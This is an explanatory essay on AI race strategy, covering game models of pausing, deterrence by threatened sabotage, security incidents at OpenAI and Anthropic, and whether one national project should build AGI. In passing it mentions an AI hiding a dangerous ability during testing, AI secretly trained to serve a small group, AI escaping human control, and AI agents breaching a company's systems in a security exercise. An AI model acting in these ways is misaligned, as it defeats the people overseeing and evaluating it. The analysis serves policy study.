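The same game can change from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma as the danger grows. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always play safe earn 59 points each. A player who always plays unsafe against a safe opponent earns 121.6 points but risks losing everything. If that risk is 30%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 51.5% it becomes a trust dilemma, and above about 92% playing safe is best whatever the opponent does.

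Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to seem before states preferred to pause. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version of their calculation, a safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If two equally matched states both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5 if the winner takes everything. A state that races alone and is sure to finish first can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*, so pausing is better if *C* is more than about 2.3.

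If the loser kept half the value of winning, pausing would be better once *C* passed about 0.67. Governments could therefore make a pause more likely by reducing the loser's losses, even if they cannot agree on how dangerous AI is.

Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the state behind keeps racing, because racing is the trailing state's only chance to catch up. They cite polls and statements by scientists as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more attractive. But governments don't necessarily share the public's fear. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

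### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Fear might restrain two governments that don't trust each other enough to hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

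Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state watches the other's AI projects. If one project seems likely to give its owner a decisive advantage, the other state sabotages it, at first secretly and then with open cyberattacks. As a last resort, it bombs the data centres. Because both sides expect this, neither tries to get decisively ahead. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of a strike before the rival finishes its system. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

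Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would give a government another reason to control its own AI companies. If a training run at OpenAI could lead China to attack American data centres, the US government would be unlikely to let OpenAI decide whether to go ahead. China would also need to believe that someone in the US government could order the run to stop.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates this argument's forecast from its recommendation. The forecast is that threats of sabotage will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that both countries should advance slowly together under such threats. Someone could accept the forecast and still look for a less dangerous arrangement.

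One objection to deterrence is that states can't see each other's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a superintelligence project. They could also miss a new training method that needs few chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model. If a breakthrough might take only days, a frightened government could decide to attack before it was sure. Spying also creates suspicion, because an agent who can monitor a project can often steal from it.

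Another objection is that the red line, the act that would trigger an attack, is unclear. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear one, a nuclear attack. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that AI already helps with AI research and will gradually take over more of it, so a state could approach the line without ever clearly crossing it. By the time a rival was sure the line had been crossed, it might have very little time to act.

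Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also think autonomous research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. If they are wrong about this, MAIM becomes much less reliable.

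The objection about escalation is harder to answer. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can restart from the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. To stop a determined state, the attacker might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would bring both sides closer to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

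Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it may as well carry on and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that gradual sabotage would still slow the project, force its owner to spend money on defences and make its intentions clear.

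They also say that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. That is largely true, since a frightened government might attack anyway. But a government that has promised to attack at a certain point will find it harder to wait for better evidence when it thinks that point has come.

Critics of MAIM have proposed two kinds of alternative. MIRI would move the red line to an earlier and more visible stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn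 that a rival might see strong defences as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### Can two governments bargain more easily than a dozen companies?

Tomasik expected governments to seize private AI projects. He thought a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, where compromise might be impossible. Two governments need only agree with each other, while a single developer that refuses to slow down can make the other eleven give up on slowing down too. Governments can also send inspectors and make an agreement binding at home, whereas companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

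A government can provide some of these advantages without taking over the companies. It can impose the same rules on every developer in its territory, or bring them together as the White House did for the Accord. It can then negotiate with other governments on the industry's behalf. Tomasik's argument therefore supports state involvement in general more than it supports seizure.

Governments have also often failed to reach useful agreements. Tomasik quotes Ted Greenwood, a scholar of arms control, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had kept the United States from a technical advance it wanted and could make. A company that breaks a contract can be sued, but no court can force a great power to keep its word. Governments may also be less willing than companies to accept second place.

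Any agreement would also need inspections that did not expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible for superintelligence, because a project would need huge data centres that satellites can already see. In the 2025 volume from Perry World House and RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about AI in general. They argue that civilian and military AI often look the same and are used throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to see too much. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards, such as distinct hardware for military AI, that would make military systems easier to recognise. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets.

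### Is the race itself the danger?

Two other contributors to the volume disagree about whether slowing the race would help. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. She compares it to the early Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises. A faster race might shorten this period, and AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react.

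Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers once had months to examine some new models, but by 2025 they often had days or weeks. He fears that governments under the same pressure will give AI more military responsibility than it can safely handle. Two automated defence systems might then react to each other and start a war before anyone could intervene.

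Brundage has a better case than Kreps for the next few years. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, and she admits that a state which reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which makes the uncertain period very long. If AGI is only a few years away, hurrying avoids much less uncertainty and leaves less time to fix whatever developers neglected.

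James Fearon, also a political scientist, doubts that the winner would gain as much as both sides fear. He argues that even with AGI, no state could be confident of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker couldn't rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, this lowers the value of winning and makes a pause easier to justify.

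But governments would have to believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they think AGI can do. A president who wrongly believed that China would soon be able to disarm the United States would have the same reason to attack as one who was right.

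## One national project or several companies: safety, theft and concentrated power

A government that took control of AGI development would still have to decide how many projects to run. It could merge the companies, close all but one of them, or keep several going under strict rules. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They are more confident that nobody should be sure a single project would be an improvement.

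### How a single project would change the race

A single American project would have no domestic competitors, so it would have less reason to neglect safety. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project can race each other too. A government could also slow a race between companies by regulating them, without merging them.

Competition sometimes makes companies more careful, because it gives them a motive to look for faults in each other's products, publish safety research, and build safer systems if customers want them. Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Claude Fable 5 that led to the June order, although Amazon invests in Anthropic as well as competing with it. But customers can reward safety only if they can tell which product is safer, and they can't judge a system that a company keeps for its own research. Competition therefore does little to encourage caution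 with unreleased systems, which may include the first AGI.

The effect on China depends mostly on the American lead. As in the formal models, a country further ahead can be more careful without falling behind. Hadshar and Davidson point out that, somewhat oddly, speeding up American work now could make it safer later by leaving more time for a pause.

A merger would change the American lead over China by *a* − *b* − *c* months, where *a* is how much sooner pooled chips would bring American AGI, *b* is the delay from the disruption of merging, and *c* is how much sooner China would finish in response. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling would bring forward the growth in training runs by about a year, so this example sets *a* at 12. If the disruption delays American AGI by 4 months and China finishes 5 months sooner, the lead grows by 3 months. If China finishes 10 months sooner, the lead shrinks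 by 2 months.

The lead would probably grow if China lacked the chips to speed up, or if the American merger went unusually smoothly. It would probably shrink if China merged its own projects more efficiently, or blockaded Taiwan to cut off America's chip supply. Hadshar and Davidson expect China to speed up and the race to intensify. Their prediction is plausible but hard to establish, because Chinese developers may already be working as fast as their chips allow.

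A larger lead makes AGI safer only if the government uses it to slow down. A president who had promised to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause when victory seemed close.

Some critics think bureaucracy would be the main benefit of a single project, because it would slow AI progress and give safety researchers more time. But bureaucracy might slow safety research as well, and a delay in the United States gives the world little extra time if China doesn't slow down too.

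### Why a government would want better security

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run that may have cost billions of dollars. For a government, the theft could also erase a lead over its rivals. If China had a 50% chance of stealing the weights, and a theft erased the American lead, a six-month lead would average only three months. A four-month lead with a 10% chance of theft would average 3.6 months, so a government might accept slower work in exchange for better security.

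*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes five levels of security that RAND researchers defined for model weights. A company at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The fourth and fifth levels are meant to stop determined states. Belfield wrote that no company had yet reached even the third level.

The top two levels would change working life considerably. Some government sites require staff to be citizens with no close family in hostile countries. Staff must answer questions about their finances and drug use, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. They may work in cramped rooms without windows, phones or ordinary office software. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research.

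A private company would struggle to adopt these rules alone. American law generally forbids it to reject job applicants for being non-citizens unless the government requires it to, and its best researchers could leave for a competitor with looser rules. The government can solve both problems without merging the companies by imposing the same rules on every frontier developer and helping to pay for them.

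### The recording device at OpenAI

Two incidents that became public in October 2026 show how outsiders or disloyal staff might obtain a developer's secrets without accessing its model weights. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. People in that room often discussed unpublished research, technical progress and dealings with the government.

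The company then put a camera in the room and filmed an engineer checking behind the television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

It is less clear whether anyone obtained the conversations. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and the charge covers trying to intercept speech as well as succeeding. The engineer, a Saudi citizen, pleaded not guilty on 6 November and faces up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*.

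The original complaint did not say what he wanted the recordings for. Prosecutors later alleged that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official had bought the tickets his wife and baby son used to leave the country (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026)). His lawyer says the official is a relative by marriage and that his wife left because of a visa problem. No court has yet decided whether he planted the device or whether any government was behind it.

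American officials immediately treated the case as a matter of national security, but the government left OpenAI in charge of its own project. The FBI's director called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why winning the global AI race mattered for national security.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

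Later that month the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), a Peruvian report based on the *Washington Post*'s coverage.

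Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached some internal information in its IT, sales and personnel systems, but said they did not reach model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude. It said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had blocked the access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

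Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing the incident down, while Cathedral has an interest in making it sound serious. Neither account suggests that the agents came close to stealing a model. Still, a hostile government could use salary records to recruit or pressure staff, and meeting transcripts might reveal which research ideas had worked. A competitor with its own chips might gain almost as much from those ideas as from a copy of the weights.

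A national project would also have employees and would probably buy outside software. Strict vetting and isolated computers might have prevented both incidents, but a government can require companies to take those measures too.

### Is one project easier to guard?

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and it could draw on the government's best protection. Hadshar and Davidson think its weights would be harder to steal. But the project would also be a more valuable target, so rivals might attack it earlier and try harder. A project much larger than the companies it replaced might also have more staff and buildings to protect.

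Critics reply that several companies are only as secure as the weakest one. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project with a 30% chance of theft, three times that of any one company, would still be safer than the five together.

That calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of a single project. If the companies rely on the same outside software, one flaw may expose all of them or none, which makes the chance of at least one theft lower than 41%. A thief who robs the weakest company may also get an inferior model. Still, the critics have the better argument unless the government enforces a high minimum standard on every company with a frontier model. Hadshar and Davidson believe the government could do this, but they say they are not security experts.

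They also expect a single project to do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the most skill and would be more strongly motivated. The Manhattan Project had tight security and a single chain of command, but Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield calls him perhaps the most important of several spies there.

### What a single project would do to power

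Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the power a single project would hold. Without competitors, it would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so the rest of the country might have only much weaker ones. Few outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. The project would also be closer to the president, who can pay attention to one project more easily than to five.

These conditions would make a coup easier. A small group could keep the strongest AI for itself, or secretly train it to favour the group's interests while it appeared to serve everyone. Competing companies might detect such training in each other's systems, and each would have its own capable AI to help it resist.

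A government could write rules to limit the project's power, for example by barring it from political lobbying or requiring it to share its models. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring such rules once it was powerful enough. Competition constrains a company even without enforced rules, because customers can leave.

Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of a disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose a single project would cut that risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who starts with a 10% risk of losing control should oppose the project, because it would remove only two points of that risk, while someone who starts with 50% should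 support it, because it would remove ten. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a single project would reduce the risk of losing control much, because they expect it to provoke China.

They would rather improve whichever arrangement a country ends up with than push for a single project. One suggestion is to let a central project do only the main training and the safety tests, while private companies adapt and sell models slightly behind its best. This would preserve competition for customers but not at the frontier, where the danger of a coup is greatest. Another is to keep several developers but require a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable model. This would preserve both kinds of competition, but the central body would need to understand the companies' unreleased work.

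Some people support a single project because they think one is inevitable and want to design it well. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but a second company could still make a profit if the revenue from AGI were more than double the cost of building it. The government can protect its security interests through contracts and supervision, as it mostly does now.

### The argument for putting a government in charge

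Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the extreme possibility that the first AGI quickly designs far better successors and its owners become powerful enough to dominate every country. The people who govern the project would then effectively govern the world. They would decide whose instructions the AI followed and could change its rules later.

The note weakly prefers a government-led project in that case, because companies designed their governance rules for running businesses and have never tested them on political power. A chief executive might outwit the board, win it over or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, power would still rest with the largest shareholders, who represent few people. Bostrom's plan for broad share ownership would solve only part of this problem. Democratic governments have at least some practice in limiting and replacing rulers.

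However, the same note gives a reason to prefer a company. A company is the kind of developer least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government has soldiers and police and can watch it or take it over. No higher authority can control a government project in this way, although other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A government-led project may therefore be more likely to gain that much power, but better suited to holding it. Forethought answers that a government would probably seize a private AGI anyway, perhaps in haste and without allies.

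The two Forethought papers conflict less than they seem to, because Hadshar and Davidson ask how many projects there should be, while the later note is about who should lead the first project to succeed. A government could closely direct several competing developers. The note leaves many considerations aside and does not claim that a government-led project would be best overall.

It argues for a group of democracies rather than one country, because the other members could resist if one turned authoritarian. Each country's share of the vote would be fixed, so none could gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after a set number of years, and members would then negotiate a new one with AI's help. This provision is hard to trust, because members that already controlled a superintelligence might refuse to renegotiate.

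The note's proposal would exclude most countries from formal control, partly because a worldwide agreement would require the United States to give up too much. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Excluded countries would receive benefits and assurances of their independence but would have little means of enforcing either.

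### Safety rules for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but proposes seven features to make a central project safer. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges some of the weaknesses listed in the table.

| Feature | What it requires | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent reporting | Tests for dangerous abilities, and protection for staff who raise concerns | A model may hide an ability during a test |
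| Emergency pauses | Power for any technician to stop a training run | A saboteur could misuse it, or managers could discourage its use |
| Oversight board | An act of Congress, and members who understand AI risk | Qualified people are scarce, and experts disagree |
| Audits and risk estimates | Staff separate from those who manage the risks | Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of catastrophe |
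| Intelligence and crisis planning | Accurate information about China's progress | Exaggerated reports could speed up the race |
| Ways to verify a treaty | New controls built into chips, or inspections | Chip controls may take years to develop |
| Limits on automated research | Enough people to check the AI's work | Research 30 times faster may need 30 times as much checking |

The board would have the most power. At several points, including before training and before using a new model internally, technical staff would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe. The project could continue only if a large majority of the board agreed. The proposal borrows from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, with no more than three from the same political party. That board can only make recommendations to the Energy Department, whereas the AGI board's decisions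 would be binding.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet produce convincing safety evidence for AI much more capable than today's. Following the rules strictly would therefore delay AGI until researchers made further breakthroughs. A government that had started the project to beat China would be under great pressure to lower the standard instead.

The proposal also largely leaves out the concentration of power. It accounts for the risk of a coup by people within the project, but the board would judge only whether a system was technically safe, not how the president used it. An AGI that reliably obeyed a president who wanted to stay in office illegally could pass all of the board's tests.

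### Sharing the project with allies and companies

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading AI and chip companies. The closest model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds in a programme led by the United States and partly funded by allies. Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best:

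| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show how large the differences are. The allied project comes first on five of the seven qualities, but that won't help if governments can't create it. The F-35 is also notorious for delays and cost overruns, which would matter more in a race.

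The partners would begin with a pilot, ordering a future generation of chips and using them to train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would build larger data centres and gradually absorb the remaining private projects by getting the best chips first. Companies would have a reason to join because they could adapt and sell the finished models. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security.

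The partnership might send the weights to approved organisations in each member country, much as an enrichment plant sends low-enriched uranium to power stations. This would spread the benefits and some of the power, but each new copy would need protection from thieves. If the partners kept the weights in one place and sold access instead, the United States could cut the others off.

Belfield thinks China would fear an allied project less than an American one, because it would be hard to plan a surprise attack without an ally or a company objecting. The Forethought note suggests a reason for China to fear an allied project more. A coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain would be stronger than the United States alone, and would leave fewer countries able to resist it.

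The partnership would also limit American power less than its name suggests. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting its partners, who would have no vote but could withdraw. The threat of withdrawal would be serious at the start, when the project needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. It would weaken as the chips arrived in American data centres, and the partners might have little left to withhold by the time the project was close to AGI. Several of them also rely on the United States for their defence.
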